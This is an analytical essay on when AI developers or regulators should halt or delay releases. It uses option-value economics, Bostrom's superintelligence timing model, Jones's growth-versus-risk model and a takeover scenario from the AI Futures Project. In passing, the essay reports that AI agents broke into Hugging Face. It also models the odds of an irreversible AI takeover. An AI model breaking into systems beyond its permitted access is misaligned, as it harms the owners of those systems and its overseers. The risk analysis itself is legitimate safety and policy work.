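Halts can have lasting effects too. A developer with a three-month lead that stops for six weeks loses half of that lead and will not regain it unless its rivals also slow down. Researchers may leave for a company that is still training models, and a dispersed team is hard to reassemble. These losses belong in c, the cost of a halt. If they double c from 1 to 2, the threshold for a model that nobody can withdraw rises from 1% to 2%. A developer can limit these losses by setting a date to reconsider. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, will continue only if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

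A release can also matter less over time. The LLaMA leak gave people something they could not easily get elsewhere, but in July 2023 Meta published a stronger successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Suppose a rival will publish an equally dangerous model 100 days after the developer's planned release date. The developer's release then adds only the harm done in those 100 days. In the earlier example, that is 10 units, which raises the halt threshold from 1% to 10%. The developer still could not take its release back, but doing so after 100 days would achieve little.

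## What is waiting worth when a step cannot be undone?

The halt threshold of c / (eL) is based on treating the decision as final. In practice, a developer can still release a model it has held back, but it cannot recall published weights. Halting therefore lets the developer decide later, when it may know more. Economists call the gain from being able to wait "option value".

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) write that someone who expects better information before making later choices will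 take a less irreversible position today, and their experimental subjects largely behaved this way.

The usual example is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. In the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. An owner who waits to find out can get 320 if the information is there and 140 if it isn't. An owner who clears the forest immediately or commits to never clearing it loses that choice.

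Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck had already pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that a company usually cannot get its money back from a factory nobody wants, but can often postpone building until it knows more about prices and costs. It should therefore often decline to build even when the expected profit is positive.

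### One release in two periods

A developer is considering publishing the weights of a finished model. If the model is safe, a release earns 10 in each of two periods. If the model is hazardous, a release does 100 of harm, and nobody can recall it. Let p again be the probability that the hazard is present.

Suppose first that the developer must decide now or never. Releasing is worth 20(1 − p) − 100p and not releasing is worth nothing, so releasing is better when 120p < 20, or when p is below 1/6 (16.7%).

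Now suppose that the developer can hold the model for one period and will learn the truth in that time. It will then release a safe model for the remaining period, earning 10, and drop a hazardous one. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p). Releasing at once is better only when

20(1 − p) − 100p > 10(1 − p)

which simplifies to 10 > 110p, or p below 9.1%. If p is 12%, releasing at once still has a positive expected value, of 5.6, but it is a mistake because waiting is worth 8.8.

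Real tests make errors. Suppose that waiting gives the developer only the result of a test with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and that the developer releases the model if there is no alarm. A safe model passes 80% of the time and then earns 10, while a hazardous one passes 20% of the time and then does 100 of harm. Waiting is worth 8(1 − p) − 20p, so releasing at once is better when 12(1 − p) exceeds 80p, which means p is below 13.0%. When p is above 28.6%, the hazard is too probable for a release even after a clean result, so the developer should drop the model or find a better test.

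If the developer learns nothing by waiting, p is the same in the second period and only one period's earnings are left to gain. Releasing then is worth 10(1 − p) less than releasing at once, so the choice is again between releasing now and never releasing, and the threshold returns to 16.7%.

Finally, suppose the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can withdraw a hazardous model after only 10 of harm. Releasing at once is worth 20(1 − p) − 10p, and waiting to learn whether the model is hazardous is still worth 10(1 − p). Release is better when 10(1 − p) is greater than 10p, or when p is below 50%. The hazard is just as likely as before, and the developer learns just as much by waiting, but waiting has lost most of its advantage because the developer can now withdraw the model after release.

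All five results fit the earlier formula, 1 / (1 + R). Waiting changes the threshold by changing what each error costs.

| Case | Loss from a false halt | Loss from a missed halt | Cost ratio | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now or never | 20 | 100 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Waiting reveals the truth | 10 | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Waiting brings an 80%/20% test | 12 | 80 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 20 | 100 | 5 | 16.7% |
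| Waiting reveals the truth, and the developer can withdraw the model | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |

Waiting for a test as weak as the laboratory trial with novices is no better than waiting with no test. A finding of "no significant difference" would lower a developer's probability from 15% only to about 11%, still too high to justify release with one period left. The developer would drop the model whatever the trial found and give up the expected gain of 2 from releasing at once, so the threshold stays at 16.7%.

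### Two quantities with one name

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. Traeger (2013) separates them in *What's the Option?* with a two-period model much like the one above. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version, the "quasi-option value", is what learning is worth to someone who is going to wait anyway. Dixit and Pindyck's version is what the decision-maker gains from being allowed to wait, which equals the value of the best choice when waiting is possible minus the value of the best choice when the decision is now or never.

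| Probability of the hazard | Release now | Wait and learn the truth | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 | Release |
| 12% | 5.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 | Wait |
| 20% | −4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Wait |

At 5%, learning the truth would spare a developer that waits an expected 5 of harm, so the quasi-option value is positive. The developer should still release, because the delay loses more than that. Showing that waiting "has option value" in this sense is therefore not enough to justify a halt. Dixit and Pindyck's option value already includes the loss from delay, so waiting is the best choice whenever it is positive. Mensink and Requate (2003) showed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that the two values differ by exactly what postponement would be worth if it brought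 no new information, which is −5.6 in the 12% row.

It is less certain how much this matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter also cites a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which 158 people were willing to pay over 75% less if they had to commit immediately than if they could wait a year to learn more. The release example is closer to the Costa Rican finding, because perfect learning lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 9.1%, the same as doubling the harm from 100 to 200 in the now-or-never case. Estimates of the harm from a dangerous model can easily differ by far more than a factor of two, so a developer choosing between refining its estimate of the harm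 and refining its theory of waiting should usually work on the harm.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example assumed that people learn the truth about the model while it is held back. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this learning by waiting, where people come to understand a technology better over time without scaling it up. They contrast it with learning by doing, where developers find out what a technology does by building or deploying more of it. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing may spread a dangerous technology that nobody can take back.

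Earlier economic models of AI regulation mostly included one kind of learning or the other. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which everyone learns at a rate that does not depend on what regulators or companies decide. Joshua Gans extended it so that learning happens only if people adopt the technology. The first assumption favours patience, while under the second a halt stops the learning as well as the harm. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, showed that the irreversibility effect can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and gave the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

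What a developer can learn during a halt depends on when it halts. A developer that halts before pre-training has no new model to examine and can learn only from older models and other research. One that halts between training and release can test the finished model, although the attack on Hugging Face showed that testing can itself cause harm.

A limited release can sometimes provide the missing information. Suppose that only customers' use of the model will show whether it is hazardous. The developer offers it through its own servers to a tenth of its customers for one period, then releases it fully if it proves safe. If the model is safe, the limited release earns 1 and the full release earns another 10. If it is hazardous, the limited release causes 10 of harm and the developer withdraws the model. The plan's expected value is 11(1 − p) − 10p, where p is the probability that the model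 is hazardous. This is positive whenever p is below 52%, and the plan beats an immediate, irreversible full release once p exceeds 9.1%. Without the option of a limited release, the developer would have to drop the model if p were above 16.7%.

If waiting would also reveal the truth, the limited release has no advantage. Below 9.1%, the developer should release the model to everyone, and above that it does better to wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of how companies adopt AI, the venture investor Tewari (2026) likewise finds that a pilot beats waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

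The 52% also depends on two assumptions that may fail for the worst hazards. One is that a tenth of the customers do a tenth of the harm. If a single customer trying to build a weapon could cause all the harm, the limited release would bring the full danger and only a fraction of the earnings. The other is that the hazard would show up in a small trial, but a rare failure might not.

### A limit on speed

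Koh and Sanguanmoo model how a regulator should treat a company that learns more than the regulator does about a technology. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. Each period, the company chooses how far to scale it up, and it can never scale back down. The company is more eager than society to go ahead, either because it does not bear all of the harm or because it keeps a large share of the gains. The regulator does not know how much the company knows or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

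The best such policy is what the paper calls an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself with only its own information, and recalculates it when it learns something new. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap.

In the release example, suppose the company would bear only 50 of the 100 units of harm. If both sides will learn the truth in a period, society should release the model only when p is below 9.1%, but the company would release it at any p up to 16.7%. At 12%, the regulator sets the cap at zero for one period, which amounts to a halt, and lifts it if the news is good. At 5%, the regulator allows the release. If the company has privately seen a test that puts the probability at 40%, it will still hold the model back because of the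 harm it would bear itself, and the cap does not require it to release. Since the company is more willing to release than society is, any evidence that makes it wait would also be reason enough for society to wait.

This policy does not prevent every bad release. If the regulator believes the figure is 5% and the company privately knows it is 12%, the company will release the model and the cap won't stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove only that society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had steered the technology using its own information, and that no other policy can guarantee more. How well the cap works therefore depends on what the regulator knows, which is a reason to give regulators technical staff and access to test results.

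Another advantage of the cap over cleverer schemes is that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. If a company expects the rules to change, it can speed up or slow down now to influence the next version. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology has only a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with the same worst-case guarantee that avoids this problem.

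Their earlier paper explains why a tax would be a poor substitute for a hard cap. A company that sees no disaster becomes a little more confident with each step, and under a tax it may become just confident enough to keep going, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. If disasters are rare and extreme, the losses from this "weak optimism" have no upper limit. A hard cap stops the company no matter how good its record looks. The same concern applies to a developer that takes a series of uneventful releases as proof of safety.

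The model leaves out much of what makes halting AI work difficult. It has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits, and the regulator can see how far the company has gone and enforce the cap perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to monitor them. They also call the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack did limited damage, so it may still support their view that people learn from scaling, but it weakens the view that developers learn in time.

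### When expecting to learn makes boldness reasonable

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the scale of the activity. Outside those cases, a developer that can choose how widely to release a model may reasonably release more now because it expects good information later.

Suppose a developer decides in each of two months what share of its customers, x, may use a model. The month's benefit is 10x − 5x², because the customers who gain most come first. There is a 10% chance that the model is hazardous. If it is, the harm equals 50 times the square of total exposure, which is the sum of the two months' shares. The developer can reduce access in the second month but cannot undo the first month's exposure.

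| What the developer expects | Share in month 1 | Share in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To learn nothing | One third | One third |
| To learn the truth after month 1 | One half | Everyone if safe, nobody if hazardous |

A developer that won't learn whether the model is hazardous has to keep exposure low in both months in case it is. One that will find out can stop in the second month if necessary, so each customer in the first month adds less to the expected harm. It can reasonably start with half of its customers rather than a third.

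In 1980, Larry Epstein set out a general condition for when the prospect of more information should raise or lower today's choice. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich built on this in 2000, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews both results. Gollier and colleagues use a standard class of models in which risks are small or the hazard is either present or absent. They compare people's risk aversion with their "prudence", which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads them to hold back today. The prospect of learning calls for more caution now if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, and for less caution if it is less than twice. For people whose aversion to a gamble depends only on the share of their wealth at stake, this means the prospect of learning favours taking more of the risk now if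 their relative risk aversion is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

Narain and colleagues think these exceptions matter less than they seem. They argue that some of the conditions in the literature are sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect, so it can hold even where they fail. They describe the two cases where the effect does fail as special and probably unimportant in practice. A later abstract, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, also reports that the effect holds more widely than people recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

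In deciding whether to halt, how the harm occurs matters more than this dispute about preferences. If harm builds up with use and the developer can withdraw the model, expecting better tests next month can be a reason to start now on a moderate scale. If the first release does all the harm, as with published weights, the all-or-nothing example applies and the same expectation is a reason to wait.

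### Precaution has sunk costs too

People who want faster AI development can also appeal to option value, because a halt or a law may itself be hard to reverse. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting, but warming that happens in the meantime is also irreversible, which favours acting. Pindyck analysed the same conflict for environmental policy in 2000. Deciding whether to wait requires comparing the two kinds of irreversibility.

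In the release example, suppose that waiting permanently loses the developer 4 on top of the earnings it delays, for instance because staff leave or a customer signs with a rival. Releasing at once is then better when 14 exceeds 110p, so the threshold rises from 9.1% to 12.7%. Waiting keeps some of its value because the loss is much smaller than the 100 of harm that a release could do. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warns that delaying any kind of decision can miss an opportunity. The post treats reversibility as a matter of degree and adds that delay can be better only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will have improved, as when developers use a pause to strengthen safeguards.

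In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses option value to argue against passing AI laws quickly. He writes that when technology outpaces the law, "the best response to a widening pace gap is often to wait". A regulator can keep its authority in reserve until it sees where problems arise, as a company can postpone an investment. He says AI would still be governed in the meantime, because the US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. He accepts that companies want clear rules, but thinks badly drafted state laws could leave them worse off.

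The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, and it suits many laws about ordinary products, where regulators can watch what goes wrong and step in. It assumes that laws are hard to undo, which Rinehart doesn't discuss, and that little irreversible harm happens during the wait. Suppose a hazard, if real, would do 100 of harm over two periods, and a permanent law that prevents any further harm costs 10 per period. Lawmakers can pass the law now, at a total cost of 20, or wait one period to learn whether the hazard is real and pass it only if it is. If only 5 of the harm would happen in the first period, the total loss from waiting is at most 15, so they should wait even if they are nearly certain the hazard is real. If 80 would happen in the first period, the expected loss from waiting is 90p, where p is the probability that the hazard is real, so they should pass the law now if p is above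 22%. If they can write the law to expire after one period unless they renew it, they should pass it now if p is above 12.5%.

Rinehart also says that detecting existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) is more important than preventing them. That may be right for a model that stays on a developer's servers, but not for one whose weights are published, because nobody can withdraw them. A lawmaker who waits for evidence about open-weight models therefore loses options each time someone publishes a dangerous one.

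## Can the cost of a halt outweigh the danger?

The halt threshold c / (eL) rises in proportion to c, the cost of the halt. Most examples so far set c at 1 and L at 100, which makes the danger by far the larger concern before anyone looks at the evidence. Someone may agree that a model is probably dangerous and still oppose a halt because they think its cost is too high.

### Who pays for a false halt

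A halt costs the developer sales and part of its lead, but society loses less because some of the money goes to other companies. Suppose a three-month halt reduces a developer's profit by $300 million, rivals gain $200 million from customers who switch, and those customers lose $50 million because the rivals' models suit them less well. Society's net loss is $150 million. If the hazard would do $10 billion of harm and the halt would prevent all of it, the halt is worth its cost to society when the probability of that harm is above 1.5%. A developer that used its own $300 million loss as the cost would set the threshold at 3%, even if it counted the public's harm in full. Losing the lead also mostly moves money from one company's shareholders to another's, though society can be worse off if the new leader is less careful.

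Patients may lose the most from a halt. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to prevent 1% of those deaths, and a six-week halt would delay the new treatments by the same amount. A false halt would then lead to about 71,000 deaths. If the halt would prevent an attack that kills 7 million people, the threshold is about 1%. If the attack would kill 700,000, the threshold is about 10%.

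Few models will offer that much. Older models stay in service during a halt, so patients miss only the new model's improvements. Where doctors already have more promising drugs than they can test, finding new ones six weeks later causes few deaths or none. But when a delay kills people, hardly anyone notices, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived with earlier treatment.

### Alarms that people stop heeding

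A false halt may also weaken the response to the next alarm. Bostrom argues that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. He also warns that if experts call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop trusting them. A safety team can therefore lose credibility by warning too often, even if no halt takes place.

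The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Suppose again that c is 1 and L is 100, and that a halt prevents all the harm. A second, equally harmful hazard may arise later. If a false halt now makes people less likely to act on the later alarm, the resulting increase in expected harm adds to the cost of the false halt.

| Fall in the chance that people act on the later alarm | Chance that the later hazard is real | Added cost of a false halt | Halt threshold now |
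|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 0 | 1% |
| 10 percentage points | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 50 percentage points | 20% | 10 | 10% |

Bostrom does not estimate how much trust a false alarm destroys, and Roulston and Smith, who studied weather warnings, assumed a convenient figure. A developer can almost ignore the loss of trust if it is small, but if it is large, the developer should require ten times as high a probability of harm before halting.

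As with weather warnings, the problem mainly affects those who can only advise. A safety team in that position can tell managers in advance how many alarms to expect. If managers know that only one alarm in 25 will be real, ten false ones in a row should not surprise them.

### An operation for a fatal condition

Bostrom makes the strongest case for accepting a high probability of disaster. He is best known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but he now compares building it to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He argues that everyone alive today will die without it, and that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

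His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If they survive the launch, their yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, launching gives (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

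The earlier formula 1 / (1 + R) gives the same answer. A permanent false halt loses 1,360 years and a missed halt loses 40, so the ratio R is 1/34 and the threshold is 34/35. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, a false halt would lose 20 years and a missed halt 40, so R would be 2 and the threshold 33%.

The 97% threshold depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, and the threshold drops to 44%. Bostrom also accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. If someone values no lifespan, however long, at more than one and a half times their present one, their threshold is 33%.

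### Now or never, and now or next year

Most proposals for a halt are temporary, and a temporary halt has a much lower threshold. Suppose superintelligence could launch today or in a year. People with 40 years left on average have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year, so 97.5% of them would live to see the later launch. Suppose also that a year of safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, from p to 0.9p. Waiting gives a better chance of the long life when

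0.975 × (1 − 0.9p) > 1 − p

which simplifies to 0.1225p > 0.025, or p above about 20%. If the year's work cuts the risk by half, waiting is better when p is above about 5%.

This ignores the year that people live while waiting. Counting it lowers the thresholds by less than a percentage point, because it is only one year against 1,400.

At a risk of 30%, never launching gives 40 expected years, launching now gives 980, and launching in a year gives 997 if the risk falls by a tenth by then. Showing that launching now is better than never launching therefore doesn't show that it is better than a one-year halt.

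Bostrom's timing model lets the launch happen at any moment while the risk falls steadily. From the formula in his appendix, people should wait as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The first column of results below comes from this formula, and the waiting times come from a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

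| Yearly fall in the risk | Halt threshold | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If safety work achieves nothing, waiting has no purpose and the threshold returns to 97%. If it works very fast, a short halt is enough, and even a small risk justifies one. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow.

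These results change under other assumptions. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% yearly discount lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once.

### A short pause late in development

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Once a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that.

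A 5% risk then falls to about 3.5% in the first 3.6 months, while 0.75% of people die, so the wait is worthwhile. Another year would reduce the risk by less than one percentage point while 2.5% of people died, so the launch should come after 3.6 months. A 20% risk falls to 14% in the same 3.6 months and to 10.5% over the next year. The second wait is also worthwhile in this case, and the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom's full calculation, which includes discounting and a better quality of life, gives the same two pauses.

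For the first 3.6 months, the simple formula puts the halt threshold at about 2%. So the paper that seems to make the best case for ignoring danger supports a brief halt at a fairly small risk, but only once the finished system is ready for study. Bostrom opposes early delays much more strongly. If the system would otherwise take five years to build and the risk is 20%, his best plan is to build it as quickly as possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than expected.

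The advice depends heavily on his assumed rates of safety progress. Adding tests to the model does not always lengthen the pause. In one example, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allow an earlier launch. His tests are weak, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten.

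Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Rules might add paperwork without reducing danger, or work might move to less careful developers. A short pause could also become a permanent ban, the outcome with the largest loss in his model. If a year's wait would halve the risk but had a 5% chance of never ending, the threshold for halting would rise from about 5% to about 13%. He is more comfortable with a leading developer pausing to use up some of its own lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

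### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He deliberately leaves out the future people whose lives extinction would prevent, planning to treat them separately. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this choice reckless. He notes that Bostrom's earlier work helped found the view that the far future matters enormously. He accuses Bostrom of publishing a conclusion in favour of speed while keeping the option of saying that it follows only from one moral view.

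The omission changes the answer a great deal. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that humanity dies out from other causes while it waits. If the goal is humanity's survival, the deaths of 2.5% of people each year are no longer a reason to hurry, because others replace them. Suppose other causes have a 0.1% chance per year of ending humanity, and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth of its current level each year. By the same reasoning, it is then best to wait until the AI risk is below about 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model for living people.

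In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not defend the view as correct or as his own overall view. He thinks it could be one part of a better theory, like one party in a parliament, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally.

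A critic answered that valuing future people less is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that most politicians would call the end of humanity a catastrophe even if everyone alive died happy. A defender of Bostrom's approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Bostrom's reply is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but it means nobody should use his 97% as a threshold for a real decision without also accepting the moral view behind it.

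Even someone who cares only about living people might object to how the model averages years of life across them. According to a footnote, p can be read as the expected share of people who die in the launch. A launch that was certain to kill 95% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would therefore be worthwhile under the simple model, because the average would be 70 years, compared with 40 without the launch.

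Haggstrom also objects that people have not agreed to the gamble. He expects most of them to refuse a chance of living to 1,000 even if the risk of everyone dying were only 1%. He accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion by pointing out that a patient deciding whether to have an operation still benefits from a calculation of the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who may act on the result, and a developer that launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

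People in different circumstances would also have good reasons to disagree about when to launch. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Someone with a 50% chance of dying within the year should accept an immediate launch at any risk up to 67%, even if waiting would halve that risk. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

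His results also depend on the death rates he assumes. If medicine without superintelligence could greatly extend life, waiting would do much less harm. In one example, he assumes death rates drop to the post-launch level as soon as the system exists, and the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 50% risk and from 6.3 to 18 years at an 80% risk. He thinks such a medical breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, but he gives no probability for it.

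### How much risk to take for economic growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. He calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show the tradeoff.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. With a 1% risk of death, one more year of AI therefore has an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%. As people get richer, they value each year of life at more years of consumption, so the expected loss grows. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

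How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, society should keep using the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, society should stop after 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12% at the start and society should not use the AI at all.

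In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk at the start and either takes it or goes on without AI at 2% growth. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Value of each further doubling of income | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
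| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the last two rows, satisfaction from income has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger risk because it directly offsets the chance of dying. This explains most of the gap between Bostrom's figures and the low thresholds in the earlier sections, because Bostrom's benefit is nearly all extra years of life. A developer that wants to justify a risky release by its benefits therefore has to show that the model would save lives. Evidence that it would make people richer is much weaker support, unless those people are poor.

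Caring more about the future can raise or lower the risk that Jones finds worth taking. With much less discounting, the risk worth taking for unlimited income falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the middle row. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

The second model, like Bostrom's simplest one, compares using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that delay may be better while safety work can still lower the risk, and that his figures apply once it no longer can. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He adds that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the risks in the table.

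## Does a halt reduce the danger or only postpone it?

Bostrom and Jones both treat delay as worthwhile only while safety work is still lowering the risk. If nothing improves during a halt, the developer faces the same hazard a few months later and has lost that time. Halt effectiveness, the e in the threshold c / (eL), is then close to zero. The value of e depends on what people do during the halt, whether the danger comes with time or with progress, and how rivals respond.

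### Danger per month and danger per step

In 2014 Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. A state hazard builds up for as long as a model exists or is in use, because each month the model could cause harm or be stolen. A step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares the first to the danger of each day a climber spends at high altitude and the second to the danger of each stretch of the climb.

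A halt to training removes the step hazard while the halt lasts, but it may not reduce the total danger if older models stay in service, because the state hazard continues. Suppose the current model has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in each month of use, and the launch of its successor brings a single 5% risk, after which the danger is over. If a six-month halt cuts the launch risk in half, the total risk is about 5.5% (3% from the current model and 2.5% from the launch), slightly more than the 5% risk of launching at once. If the developer also withdraws the current model for those six months, the total is 2.5%.

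### A scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe

Any estimate of what a halt could achieve depends on assumptions about how dangerous development is and how fast safety work reduces the danger. In an example from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the dangerous period begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of controlling AI.

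Gan builds a model around these figures. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers (45%), research on stronger models (50%) and safety research (5%). Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later hazard by the same proportion. The danger at each moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Adding up the rates over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, not halt effectiveness. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

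Gan treats the 40% case as a 12-month pause at the start, during which the usual safety research continues. To reach 40%, each month of that research must remove 8.3% of all the later hazard that remains. After 12 months, 35.6% of the later hazard is left, or 0.493. The existing model adds 0.018 during the pause, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40%.

The same model shows how much depends on what the laboratory does with the year. In each row of the next table, the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and then develops at its original pace. The first row follows from Gan's figures. The last column uses c = 1 and L = 100, as in earlier examples.

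| Safety research during the pause | Probability of catastrophe | Halt effectiveness | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces nothing useful | 76% | below 0 | none |
| Continues as usual | 40% | 47% | 2.1% |
| Also gets the computing power freed from research on stronger models | 15% | 80% | 1.2% |

Even if the laboratory learns nothing during a pause, the pause could still reduce the danger, because computing power keeps growing. The laboratory can then move through the most dangerous stage faster and spend less time exposed to its state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The benefit also disappears if very fast progress is more dangerous in itself, which is the usual worry about a build-up of unused computing power. If the laboratory instead slows down, cutting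 its research on stronger models so that the period lasts 30 months, and safety research is useless, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points.

### Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research

The 8.3%, the most important number in the model, comes from two illustrative guesses and Gan's decision to treat a system of risk limits as a pause. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give about 3.6% a month. Gan says nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei has argued that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but he gives no figure that a regulator could use.

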